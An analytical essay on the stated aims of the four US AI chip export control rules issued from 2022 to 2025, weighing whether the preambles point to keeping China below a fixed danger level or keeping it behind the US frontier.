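# Stated aims of US AI chip export controls from 2022 to 2025

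## The four rules and the two kinds of goal

Between October 2022 and January 2025 the US Department of Commerce issued four major rules restricting exports of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the equipment for making them. The last also covered some finished AI models. China was the main target throughout. The department gave its reasons in each rule, at first citing weapons, military modernization and surveillance. In later rules it added the training of frontier models (those among the most capable at a given time), China's drive to make its own chips, and the spread of advanced AI around the world.

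It is less clear whether those reasons amount to a single goal. The United States might have wanted to keep China below some dangerous level of AI capability, or to keep it behind the most advanced AI, however capable that became. The two aims can call for the same policy for a while, but a policy can achieve one and fail at the other.

### Export controls, and why chips matter to them

An export control is a legal restriction on sending goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. It usually works through licenses. The exporter applies for one, and officials approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles most "dual-use" items, meaning those with both civilian and military applications. BIS says relatively few dual-use exports need a license. Whether one is needed depends on the item's technical characteristics,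 its destination, the buyer and what the buyer will do with it.

*The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) dates the modern US export control system to 1940, when Congress let the President control exports of military equipment. In 1949 Congress made export controls a standing peacetime tool of national security and foreign policy, and the United States and its European allies soon coordinated their restrictions on the Soviet bloc and China. Today the State Department licenses munitions exports, the Treasury Department administers sanctions, and the Commerce Department controls exports of dual-use goods, including chips.

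BIS drafts the chip rules. According to GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* (2024), a report by the audit office of Congress, six other departments review them before they come out: Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury. Defense, Energy and State also help judge license applications, and a dispute among them can go as far as the President. BIS applies a presumption of denial to the most sensitive sales, so officials refuse an application unless the applicant overcomes that default.

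Each rule opens with a preamble, which gives the agency's reasons and has no legal force, followed by the regulatory text, which binds exporters and lists the products, countries and conditions. Most of the direct evidence about the chip controls' purpose comes from preambles. It therefore shows what seven departments were willing to endorse, which may be broader or vaguer than what any one official had in mind.

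Governments can exert some control over AI through chips because developers need many fast chips to train a large model. A model consists largely of weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly until the model performs well on its data. The total number of arithmetic operations in a training run is its training compute. A large run might take 10^26 operations. A chip that performed 10^15 operations a second without a pause would need about 3,200 years to complete them, while ten thousand such chips would need about 116 days. Officials can also count chips and stop them at a border far more easily than they can stop ideas or files.

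The supply chain is the other half of the explanation. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, described the United States and a small number of democratic allies as the only producers of advanced chips and of many key inputs, and concluded that export controls could work as a nonproliferation tool. GAO notes that for some steps and materials, chipmakers depend on a handful of suppliers in places such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. That concentration is neither total nor permanent. The Chinese company Huawei has since developed its own AI chips, though BIS judged in May 2025 that it had done so in violation of US controls, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

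Much of this production happens outside the United States, where American export law would not ordinarily apply. BIS therefore uses foreign direct product rules, which bring certain foreign-made goods under US jurisdiction if their makers used American technology, software or equipment. A chip made in Taiwan can need a US license to be shipped to China, even if it never enters the United States.

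### The rules and their dates

BIS released each of the four rules a few days before it appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, so different writers give different dates for the same rule.

| Rule | Released | Published | What it restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 7 October 2022 | 13 October 2022 | Advanced AI chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment for China |
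| October 2023 | 17 October 2023 | 25 October 2023 | More chips and equipment, and sales to more countries |
| December 2024 | 2 December 2024 | 5 December 2024 | Further chipmaking equipment, and high-bandwidth memory |
| AI Diffusion Rule | 13 January 2025 | 15 January 2025 | Advanced chips worldwide, and the weights of some closed AI models |

The first rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022) set the pattern for the later ones. It added chips above a stated performance level, and certain machines that make advanced chips, to the Commerce Control List, the bureau's catalog of controlled items, and required a license to send them to China. It also required Americans to get a license before helping Chinese plants produce advanced chips, even if they could not tell what the chips were for. Most applications to export the listed chips to China faced a presumption of denial.

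A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised the whole scheme with two rules issued on the same day. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) covered chips and supercomputers, and a companion rule covered equipment. GAO therefore counts three key rules by the end of 2023, while the table has two. BIS changed the technical limits after Nvidia, the American chip designer, made versions of its products for China that fell just under the old limits. It also added countries to the list, partly to stop buyers from getting around the controls.

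The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the December 2024 package in a press release, *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). BIS's main rule in the package, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), covered more kinds of chipmaking equipment, as well as high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to AI chips fast enough to keep them running. As before, a companion rule accompanied it, adding 140 Chinese entities to the Entity List, a register of foreign companies and organizations that face extra license requirements.

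The fourth and broadest rule was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It extended the license requirement for advanced chips to the whole world and added a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. According to *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a White House fact sheet released the same day, 18 close allies and partners would be able to buy chips without restriction. Most other countries could buy limited quantities. The rule did not stop anyone from publishing open weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records that, under the next administration, the bureau told its officers not to enforce the requirements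 due to begin on 15 May 2025.

All four rules were "interim final", so BIS could enforce them before the public had finished commenting. BIS told GAO that it chose this form partly to keep buyers from stockpiling.

### Two ideas in one statute

BIS issued the rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Congress passed the Act to replace a 1979 statute that had last expired in 2001. After that expiration, presidents had kept the controls in force under emergency powers. The new Act has no expiration date. Its opening statement of policy, now section 4811 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, has eleven paragraphs and contains both goals.

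One kind of goal is denial. In the first paragraph Congress made it US policy to restrict items that would make a "significant contribution to the military potential of any other country" to the detriment of American security. The phrase dates back at least to the 1979 statute, which is reproduced on GovInfo, the government's publishing site. It concerns what an item would do in the other country's hands. The second paragraph gives more specific purposes, including countering weapons proliferation, terrorism and military programs that pose a threat, and protecting human rights. The proliferation it refers to is that of weapons of mass destruction. A chip can help a government design a warhead or track its citizens regardless of how good American chips have become.

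The other goal is to stay ahead of other countries. Controls should also "preserve the qualitative military superiority of the United States", and in the third paragraph Congress declared that national security requires the country to "maintain its leadership in the science, technology, engineering, and manufacturing sectors". Superiority and leadership are comparative, so a country can lose either without getting any worse if another catches up.

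So the statute contains both, but they match the two goals only roughly. Congress set no level at which another country's military potential becomes unacceptable, and no size for the American lead. It also wrote the leadership paragraph partly to restrain export controls. Officials must keep evaluating how the controls affect US leadership and competitiveness, and avoid harming either. A control that cost American chip designers their foreign revenue could harm US leadership even if it slowed China down.

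The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has used the paragraph in that way. In the October 2023 preamble, BIS referred to it when explaining that the first rule had tried not to undercut American technology leadership. In January 2025, BIS quoted it as a reason for giving companies more time to comply. A reference to "leadership" in a preamble is therefore weak evidence that the agency wanted to hold China back. The qualitative superiority clause would be better evidence, since Congress listed it among the purposes of control. BIS invoked the goal of denial in the December 2024 preamble, where it quoted the words about military potential.

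The eleventh paragraph allows officials to use their authority only "in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the ten before it. This gives an agency a legal reason to mention both denial and leadership in a rule's preamble, whichever it cares about more, so the mention of both is little evidence of its priorities.

### What the two goals mean

A fixed-capability goal is to keep a rival's capability, R, below a danger level, D, regardless of the leader's capability, L. A frontier-relative goal is to keep R some distance below L, whatever level R reaches.

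Frontier-relative goals come in two forms. A bounded lead aims for a set gap, such as staying two chip generations ahead. Once that gap is secure, the leader has no reason to tighten controls further and may even sell the rival better goods. With a maximal lead, a larger gap is always better. According to GAO, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan announced in September 2022 that US policy would move from a bounded lead to a maximal one.

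A hypothetical example shows how far the goals can diverge. Suppose the leader trains its best model with 10^26 operations, the rival trains its best with 10^25, and a model becomes dangerous at 10^26. Suppose also that the leader's training compute grows fourfold a year and the rival's grows threefold. After t years, the leader uses 10^26 × 4^t operations and the rival uses 10^25 × 3^t.

| Years from the start | Leader's operations | Rival's operations | Leader's advantage |
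|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 10 times |
| 1 | 4.0 × 10^26 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 13 times |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 9.0 × 10^25 | 18 times |
| 2.1 | 1.8 × 10^27 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 18 times |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10^27 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 24 times |

The rival reaches the danger level when 3^t equals 10, which happens after about 2.1 years. By then the leader's advantage has grown from 10 times to about 18 times, so the relative goal is met but the fixed goal has failed. Measuring the gap in years gives the same result. If the leader had been growing at the same rate before the start, the rival was about 1.7 years behind at the start and is 2.1 years behind when it reaches the danger level.

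At that point, each of the three possible goals leads to a different policy. An official with a fixed goal needs to tighten the controls and is already late. An official who wants a bounded lead of ten times could loosen them, because a tenfold gap would allow the rival 1.8 × 10^26 operations, nearly twice the danger level. An official who wants a maximal lead would keep trying to widen it, and would do so just as hard if there were no danger level.

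Conversely, the fixed goal can be met while the lead nearly disappears. If the leader stops at 10^26 operations while the rival keeps tripling each year, the rival reaches 9 × 10^25 after two years. That is still under the danger level, but the leader's advantage has shrunk from 10 times to 1.1 times.

Slowing the rival helps with either goal, which is one reason people so easily confuse the two. But a fixed goal is much harder to meet permanently, because any steady growth eventually takes the rival past the danger level. Even at a growth rate of only 1.5-fold a year, the rival would pass it after about 5.7 years. Unless the controls can stop the rival's growth altogether, they can realistically only delay that point, and the value of the delay depends on what the leader does with it. A government might use the time to build defenses, for instance. The lead would then be a means to safety,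 and the official seeking it would still care about the danger level.

The example also leaves out improvements in training methods, which reduce the number of operations needed for a given capability. If these improvements halved the requirement every year, the rival would become dangerous after about 1.3 years. The leader would benefit from the same methods, so the ratio between the two would not change. A fixed limit on capability therefore requires a limit on compute that falls over time.

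### Evidence that would tell the goals apart

Four kinds of evidence bear on which goal a government has.

| Evidence | Fixed-capability goal | Bounded lead | Maximal lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm named | A use that does damage whatever the leader has | Losing a set margin of superiority | Any narrowing of the gap |
| Benchmark | A set level of capability | The leader's position less a set gap | The leader's position |
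| Chip thresholds | Stay put, or fall as methods improve | Rise as the leader advances | Stay put or fall as the leader advances |
| Success | The rival still lacks the capability | The gap is at least the set size | The gap has grown |

The harm a rule names is the easiest part of it to find and also to misread. Mass surveillance is fairly unambiguous, because a larger American lead in AI does not help its victims. "Military modernization", a phrase BIS used from the first rule onward, is ambiguous. It can refer to a particular weapon that China should not have, or to the balance of forces between China and the United States, in which only relative strength counts.

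When an agency commits itself to a benchmark, the benchmark is better evidence of which kind of goal it has. A set number of computing operations, or a named ability such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, points to a fixed goal, while a comparison with the best American model or the newest American chip points to a relative one. But an agency may base its number on where the leader stands that year, so a number that looks fixed may reflect a relative goal. Whether the agency later changes the number as the leader advances will show which kind of goal it had.

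Changes in the thresholds can distinguish a bounded lead from the other two goals, but they cannot by themselves distinguish a fixed goal from a maximal lead. If BIS raised the permitted performance of exported chips each time American chips improved, that would be a good sign of a bounded lead. An unchanged threshold fits a fixed goal, but it fits a maximal lead equally well, because the gap widens every year that the leader advances while the limit on the rival's chips stays the same.

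The best evidence of which goal officials hold is what they count as success, especially when a result would meet one goal but not the other. If a Chinese model could help build a biological weapon, the controls would have failed under a fixed goal, even if American models were three years ahead. A Chinese model that came close to the American frontier but had no dangerous use would be a setback only for those seeking the largest possible lead.

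## The October 2022 and October 2023 rules: from weapons and surveillance to frontier AI training

### The harms BIS named in 2022

In the preamble to the October 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security listed what it believed China was already doing with advanced chips and supercomputers. It said China's armed forces were using them to make decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate, and in autonomous systems for radar, signals intelligence, jamming and "cognitive" electronic warfare, in which software learns to counter an enemy's signals. Weapons designers were running calculations for nuclear weapons and for hypersonic and other advanced missiles, and the state was tracking its citizens with AI tools "without regard for basic human rights". The bureau's *Procedures for Access to the Public Briefing on Additional Export Controls* (2022), a notice about a telephone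 briefing on the rule, gives a shorter list: weapons of mass destruction, military modernization and human rights abuses. Neither list includes the loss of an American lead in AI.

Most of these harms, including better warheads and surveillance, do not depend on how far ahead the United States is. Military decision-making and electronic warfare are less clear-cut, because a commander's speed matters relative to the enemy's and jamming has to work against a particular radar. A goal of keeping the United States ahead would therefore address some of the harms on the 2022 list, though BIS did not describe them in those terms.

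BIS also set no level at which these abilities would become unacceptable. It wrote of China improving its calculations and decisions, which implies that China could already do both. It repeated a 2015 finding that China's National University of Defense Technology had built two supercomputers, TianHe-1A and TianHe-2, with American processors, and its belief that both were used for nuclear explosive work. The rule comes closest to setting a danger level in its definition of a supercomputer, a system capable of at least 100 petaflops (10^17 operations a second) at 64-bit precision, or 200 petaflops at 32-bit precision, in a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less. When a commenter asked which supercomputers worried the agency, BIS pointed to that definition and said the 2022 preamble had already identified the concern. In that preamble, BIS had explained why supercomputers matter to weapons design,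 but not why they become dangerous at 100 petaflops.

BIS then said it intended to limit China's ability to obtain advanced chips, or to develop AI and supercomputers further, "for uses that are contrary to" American national security and foreign policy interests. It applied the same words to chipmaking equipment, after acknowledging that such equipment had also transformed civilian fields such as health care and transport. These words limit the stated aim to certain uses rather than Chinese AI as a whole, so a Chinese hospital's diagnostic model falls outside it, however good the model is. An official who wanted the largest possible lead in AI would have no reason to add them, since the hospital's model also contributes to China's experience and income.

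In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) noted that China had announced its intent to lead the world in AI by 2030, but it did not say that the United States had to prevent this. In BIS's press release for the rule, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), Assistant Secretary Thea Kendler mentioned the same ambition and went straight on to China's use of the technology to watch its citizens and modernize its military.

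BIS wrote that the ability to produce such advanced chips "indigenously within China" would be contrary to US interests. This objection is broader than the others because it covers the manufacturing capacity itself, whatever the chips are for. The sentence follows a passage on China's nuclear arsenal, in which BIS quoted an intelligence forecast that the stockpile would at least double within a decade. BIS may therefore have meant only chips for weapons, but it did not say so.

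### From military uses to a countrywide control

Alan Estevez, the under secretary in charge of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in the bureau's 2022 press release that his "north star" was to keep sensitive technology with military applications from China's military, intelligence and security services. The rule went further and covered every buyer in China, with a presumption of denial in most cases. BIS justified this wider scope by citing military-civil fusion, China's policy of removing barriers between its civilian and military technology sectors.

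BIS already restricted what Americans could do to help foreign weapons programs, but generally only if they knew their work contributed to one. BIS argued that China's military-civil fusion makes it harder to tell which items are for restricted uses, so fewer people have the knowledge that would trigger the control. It therefore required a license for Americans to support advanced Chinese chipmaking, whatever they knew about the end use. For the chips themselves, BIS based the presumption of denial on the risk that buyers would use them against US interests, which include promoting human rights.

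In 2022 BIS fully explained its reasoning about military-civil fusion only for the control on Americans' activities. A year later it applied that reasoning to exports in general. Replying to a comment on the benefits of trade with China, BIS wrote that fusion had made it much harder for the government and exporters to identify sales that would serve only civilian purposes.

That reasoning can justify refusing a sale even if most Chinese buyers are harmless. Let p be the chance that a sale leads to a harmful use, H the damage if it does, and B the benefit of a sale that stays civilian. Refusal is better when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × B, which is the same as p being greater than B / (B + H). If the damage is 20 times the benefit, refusal is better whenever the chance of harmful use exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. If the damage is twice the benefit, the chance has to exceed 1 in 3.

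BIS published no estimate of any of these quantities. It came closest in 2023, in its reply to a commenter who questioned the wording of the control on Americans' activities. BIS admitted that some advanced chipmaking in China and other countries under a US arms embargo might have nothing to do with weapons of mass destruction, but said there was a "significant possibility" that it could be connected to them.

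The calculation also depends on officials being unable to sort buyers by risk, since otherwise they would refuse the risky ones and approve the rest. BIS also used the Entity List to sort buyers, and in the 2022 rule it tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organizations already on the list, from the National University of Defense Technology to commercial AI companies such as SenseTime and Megvii. But a listed buyer can act through an unlisted company, and a chip's owner can switch it from online shopping to missile simulation without moving it, so the exporter will not see the change.

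BIS did think it could distinguish between some buyers. It agreed to consider applications for chipmaking items case by case when the recipient in China was headquartered in the United States or certain partner countries, taking account of the technology, the customers and the company's compliance plans. This is consistent with the fusion argument, which concerns Chinese companies' ties to their own state. It also means BIS presumed that sales to Chinese-owned companies were risky. Applicants could still try to show that a sale was harmless, but in the first year BIS reported fewer than the roughly 1,700 extra applications a year it had forecast from the 2022 controls. It did not explain the shortfall. Some exporters may have seen little point in applying.

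A countrywide control aimed at military uses is defensible if misuse would be very damaging and officials cannot tell which buyers would misuse the chips. BIS gave reasons to believe that officials cannot tell. It also described the kinds of damage misuse could do, but did not show how much a typical sale would add to them.

The frequent references to weapons of mass destruction also had a legal function. As BIS noted, the Export Control Reform Act directs the government to control Americans' activities related to a short list that includes nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and foreign military intelligence. To regulate an American engineer who services machines in a Chinese chip plant, BIS needed to connect the plant with something on that list. The preamble may therefore emphasize nuclear weapons more than officials did in their own thinking. One commenter objected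 to requiring a license on the mere theory that a chip could contribute to such weapons. BIS answered that China's use of chips in these programs justified a greater duty to investigate.

Once officials treat any civilian chip as a possible military one, the language about use loses most of its practical effect. The controls cover the hospital even though the stated aim does not. In practice, BIS can limit only the computing power available to China as a whole, and officials with a fixed-capability goal or a maximal-lead goal would limit the same thing.

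The wording still affects what would count as a reason to relax the control. If China separated its civilian and military sectors and let inspectors confirm it, the military-civil fusion argument would no longer support a presumption of denial for civilian buyers, but an official who wanted the largest possible lead would see no reason to relax the control.

In its reply on trade, BIS said that it had chosen focused controls to avoid impairing civilian trade, and denied that they were protective trade measures. The claim about civilian trade is only partly right, because the controls target particular products rather than particular users, so a Chinese retailer that wants the best AI chips will ordinarily not get them. But BIS treated the lost trade as a harm to limit, whereas someone who wanted a maximal lead would see slower civilian AI in China as a benefit.

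### Frontier models become the main concern

In its reasons for the 2022 rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) mentioned AI as one of several things that advanced chips make possible, but did not discuss how developers train models. In October 2023, BIS repeated the harms it had cited earlier but put AI models at the center of them. It wrote that China wanted advanced chips to develop and deploy such models, which could improve the design and use of weapons and surveillance systems. It was particularly concerned about "advanced or frontier AI capabilities", and gave the example of large "dual-use AI foundation models with capabilities of concern". Developers train foundation models on a broad range of data, and people can then adapt them to many tasks, civilian or military.

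BIS argued that such a model could help engineers design better weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and help commanders plan and make decisions. It also listed possible uses in advanced warfare, including uncrewed combat systems, automatic target recognition, cyberattacks and guidance for hypersonic missiles. This part of the preamble barely mentions domestic surveillance, although BIS still named it in the introduction.

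The attention to models strengthens the fusion argument, though BIS did not explain why. In 2022, BIS's main examples were supercomputers at known institutions, which officials could put on a list. But the owner of a model trained in a commercial data center can copy the file and give it to the army, and the same model might write software for both a bank and a missile program. By the time officials learn how someone is using the model, it has already been trained.

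BIS used "frontier" and "capabilities of concern" in the same sentence and gave no test for either. Whether a model is "frontier" depends on how it compares with other models, but a model that can help design a warhead can still do so after newer models overtake it. In a question to the public about cloud computing, BIS suggested that a model's size, training compute or training data might identify the models it had in mind, but it proposed no numbers.

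BIS's stated concern about frontier models was their potential military use, not how close Chinese developers were to American developers. It probably used the frontier as a proxy for danger because the most capable models of 2023 were also the most likely to have military value. This proxy becomes less reliable with time, because a model at the frontier in 2023 would later fall far behind it but remain just as useful to a weapons designer.

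BIS said it had learned that some uncontrolled chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It was comparing them with the chips it had controlled in October 2022. BIS was maintaining a limit it had already set, which suits a fixed goal or a maximal lead. An official who wanted a bounded lead would have asked how far the uncontrolled chips lagged behind the latest American ones.

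Several changes in the 2023 rule follow from the concern with training. BIS added a limit on performance density, a chip's computing power relative to its area, to prevent buyers from making up for the loss of the most powerful chips by combining many smaller ones. It also exempted some less powerful chips not designed or marketed for data centers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the license requirement to companies headquartered in China even when they operated elsewhere, explaining that they could otherwise set up data centers in other countries and keep training their models there. It did not yet stop Chinese customers from renting computing power in someone else's data center, but it said it was concerned about this and asked for advice. BIS's companion rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), addressed comments on chipmaking equipment and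 revised those controls.

BIS also asked the public whether engineers could build AI chips that would work together in small groups but not in large ones. In the design it sketched, up to 256 chips could exchange data quickly with one another, but communication with anything outside the group would be limited to one gigabyte a second in at least one direction. The chips would use cryptographic signatures to identify one another. A customer could then train small and medium-sized models, but could not link many groups to train a large one. BIS said it could exempt such products from the control.

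The exemption would have helped much of China's AI industry, so it is hard to reconcile with the aim of a maximal lead in AI. It makes more sense if the purpose was to keep certain large models out of China's reach. But BIS may also have hoped to preserve some American sales, and it was only asking for proposals, so the question is evidence only of what officials were willing to consider.

BIS also asked whether commercial data centers would increasingly meet the definition of a supercomputer, and what criteria might exempt those in the private sector while still covering machines that support foreign government agencies. It was considering whether to narrow the effect of a fixed threshold as technology advanced, because of how the machines were used rather than the size of the American lead. This is in some tension with the fusion argument, because if officials could recognize a data center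 that was "strictly involved in the commercial sector", they would have less need to presume that Chinese buyers were a military risk.

The best evidence in the 2023 preamble for a relative goal is BIS's statement, made twice, that advanced AI models would serve China's goal of surpassing the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. BIS cited the Annual Threat Assessment of February 2023, a public report by the US intelligence agencies. By this standard, the outcome to avoid is China becoming militarily stronger than the United States, and any American lead would be enough.

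This is not a goal of leading in AI. China could match American models and still have weaker armed forces, or it could overtake the United States militarily through shipbuilding and missile production. BIS was also describing what China wanted. It did not say the controls were meant to keep American forces superior, although the statute contained language it could have used to say so.

The wording of the press releases also changed slightly. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security described its targets as high-end chips "used in military applications". The equivalent sentence in its 2023 release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, refers to chips "critical for military advantage". One side has an advantage over another, so the newer phrase suggests a relative goal, though the change may be only stylistic. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in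 the 2023 release that the rules maintained a "clear focus on military applications" and confronted the threat from military-civil fusion.

The 2023 release does not contain the word "frontier". Its examples of dangerous AI are close to the ones BIS gave in 2022: military decision-making, electronic warfare and facial recognition surveillance. The new emphasis on frontier models therefore appeared only in the preamble.

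### How BIS answered objections

In its 2023 chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded to 43 comments on the 2022 rule, organizing its replies under 78 topics. The replies are useful evidence of the controls' aims because commenters described those aims in their own terms, and BIS accepted some descriptions more readily than others.

One commenter argued that China's military systems rely mainly on older chips made in China, which US controls would barely affect, and that China could probably make advanced chips for AI-driven weapons if it needed them, though later and at greater cost. BIS conceded that some Chinese weapons might not rely on the most advanced chips, but replied that these chips were critical for the most advanced systems, such as hypersonic missiles, and for the supercomputers that China uses to design and produce weapons.

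The part of BIS's reply about supercomputers is the stronger half, because it concerns the chips used in the design laboratory, and the age of the chips in the finished missile does not affect it. BIS offered no evidence in its reply for the claim about hypersonic missiles. It also did not answer the point about delay or say what the United States would do with the extra time.

Another commenter came close to describing a contest over each country's position relative to the AI frontier. Because AI was likely to be important to security and prosperity, the commenter expected China to face great pressure to stay at the frontier, and expected that pressure to grow as chips made elsewhere outpaced those available to Chinese developers. BIS acknowledged this comment together with another on human rights, but wrote mostly about human rights and did not say that the widening gap was the purpose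 of the controls. It said China had been open about the importance of advanced AI to military-civil fusion and had repeatedly used advanced technology against its own people. It cited Xinjiang, where China has detained and closely monitored Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. BIS had put the regional public security bureau and 18 local bureaus on the Entity List in 2019.

This is modest evidence against a relative goal, because the harm BIS chose to cite does not depend on the American lead. The evidence is only modest because agencies often avoid endorsing a commenter's predictions, and BIS was answering two commenters at once.

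One commenter praised the CHIPS Act, which provided more than $52 billion to support the American semiconductor industry, and wrote that it would keep the United States ahead and help preserve its "large technological differential" over China. BIS distinguished the Act from the 2022 rule in its reply. It said it had designed the rule to address China's acquisition of these capabilities and their use in applications related to weapons of mass destruction, while the CHIPS Act was important for American leadership. BIS concluded that the most effective policy would restrict key technologies where national security and foreign policy required it and also promote the leadership of the United States and its allies.

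On this account, the controls exist to deny China dangerous capabilities, and the subsidies exist to keep the United States ahead. This is the clearest separation of the two goals in either preamble, and it counts against reading the controls as an attempt to maximize the US lead. But slowing China and speeding up the United States both widen the gap between them, and BIS did not say it was indifferent to that result. In a separate reply, it described the 2022 controls as consistent with National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's announced policy of seeking a maximal lead.

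Another objection was that the controls had significantly boosted China's own suppliers of chipmaking materials. BIS accepted that Chinese companies might try to fill gaps in the market. It said it had aimed the controls at "key gateway items", which Chinese companies needed but no one in China made. It asked the public for information about Chinese suppliers and said it would monitor their development and adjust the controls as necessary.

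This introduces another benchmark, what China can make for itself. It determines whether a control can work, but it is little evidence of why the United States wants one, because denying a product achieves nothing if the buyer can get an equivalent at home, whether the aim is to prevent a dangerous capability or to widen a lead. It also gives BIS a reason to keep moving its controls, since each time Chinese companies learn to make one item, BIS has to find another that they still need to import.

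### What the wording supports

| Phrase | Rule | Goal it supports | Limits of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "for uses that are contrary to" US interests | 2022 | Fixed-capability | Names harmful uses but sets no level |
| "indigenously within China" | 2022 | Either | Objects to a capacity, with no stated limit or comparison |
| "capabilities of concern" | 2023 | Fixed-capability | BIS did not define the capabilities |
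| "nearly comparable AI model training capability" | 2023 | Fixed-capability or maximal lead | Compares chips with those controlled in 2022 |
| "frontier" | 2023 | Frontier-relative | The reasons given concern military uses |
| "surpassing the military capabilities" of the US and its allies | 2023 | Frontier-relative | Describes China's goal, and concerns armed forces |
| "technology leadership" | 2023 | Frontier-relative | BIS associated it mainly with promoting US industry |

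Some of these phrases are better evidence of the rules' aim than others. When BIS explained what a restriction was meant to prevent, it usually named a harmful use or a dangerous capability. It used comparative language mostly to describe China's ambitions and other American policies. This suggests that the stated aim of both rules was to keep China below a fixed level of capability, though BIS left that aim incomplete by never saying how much capability would be too much.

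Of the possible aims, a bounded lead over China has the least support in the rules. BIS did not say how large a lead would be enough, or when it would allow China better chips because American ones had improved. It did not state a maximal lead as its purpose in either preamble. But it also did not say what level of capability would be dangerous, and it treated nearly every Chinese buyer as suspect, so it set no clear limit on how far the controls could go.

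## The December 2024 rule: preventing a self-sufficient Chinese chip industry

In its October 2022 preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) objected only briefly to advanced chip production inside China. In December 2024 it made that production its main subject. BIS explained that it had restricted chipmaking equipment in 2022 because "indigenous production is another means" of obtaining advanced chips. On this reasoning, chips made in China raise the same concerns for officials as imported ones.

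### What BIS meant by self-sufficiency

BIS began the December preamble by saying that Chinese political and scientific leaders had sought an "independent and controllable" chip industry for decades, meaning one that the government fully controls and that does not rely on foreign suppliers. It noted that Chinese state media had called chips the "main battlefield" of military-civil fusion, the policy through which the Communist Party aims to build a world-class military by 2049. BIS called an independent chip industry a "critical factor" in reaching that goal.

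BIS objected to China having a chip industry that was both independent of foreign suppliers and able to produce "advanced-node" chips, its term for processors and memory that meet certain technical criteria. A country can have either one without the other. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, says that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was already selling chips of the 7-nanometer generation by July 2022 at the latest. But it still depended on foreign equipment.

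American officials can hold down what Chinese chip plants produce only as long as the plants need foreign machines and spare parts. BIS did not put the argument this way, but its treatment of equipment makers fits it. BIS widened an existing rule under which exporters need a license to send any item on the Commerce Control List to a Chinese company for developing or producing certain chipmaking equipment. The controls therefore cover parts for chipmaking machines as well as the machines themselves.

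### From equipment to military power

BIS argued that Chinese plants need certain machines to make advanced chips, that these chips make large AI models and supercomputers possible, and that the models and supercomputers strengthen China's armed forces and weapons programs. It gave the most support for the claim about machines and the least for the claim about military power.

BIS described what each newly controlled type of machine does. Some etching tools cut deep, narrow holes through silicon so that manufacturers can stack memory chips and wire them together. Some measuring tools check how precisely one printed layer lines up with the next. That precision is essential for multipatterning, in which a plant prints a very fine pattern in several passes because its lithography machine is too old to print it in one. SMIC had already used multipatterning to make its 7-nanometer chips, according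 to CSIS.

BIS also reported that Chinese "entities of concern" had kept buying foreign-made equipment that depended on American technology. It said American tools were so common in chip plants that exporters should presume any chip had passed through at least one, and it used this finding to claim jurisdiction over certain foreign machines that contain even a single chip. BIS published no purchase figures and referred to its supply chain data only in general terms, so outsiders can check the engineering claims but not the scale of the problem.

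The claim that advanced chips help AI also rests mostly on engineering, and few people would dispute it. Newer chips do more calculations with the same power, so a designer can fit more computing into a small autonomous weapon or a large data center. But plants that make advanced chips also make them for products other than AI systems. CSIS mentions that Huawei put a 7-nanometer SMIC processor in a smartphone in 2023. BIS did not estimate how much of China's advanced chip output would go to AI.

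The evidence for the military value of AI is weaker. BIS wrote that large models can review great volumes of information and condense it into points that a commander can act on, which could "alter the nature of warfare". This is plausible, but BIS supported it only by pointing to the models' rapid general improvement. In 2022 it had named two Chinese supercomputers and the military university that built them, but in explaining the 2024 controls it identified no Chinese weapon or command system that used a large model. It may have had such evidence and kept it secret.

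The quotations about 2049 are good evidence of what China's leaders want, but offer little evidence of how much an independent chip industry would add to China's military strength. 2049 was 25 years away when BIS issued the rule, so a control that set Chinese chipmaking back by five years would leave it 20 years to recover. Affecting the outcome in 2049 would take either a much longer delay or repeated tightening. BIS did not say how long it expected to hold production back.

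### The separate case for controlling memory

Until December 2024, Chinese companies could buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in large quantities. BIS noted that almost all advanced chips for AI data centers contain it.

BIS had also identified Chinese AI chips' reliance on imported HBM as a weak point. CSIS reports that Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominated the world HBM market, and that Samsung was Huawei's most notable supplier.

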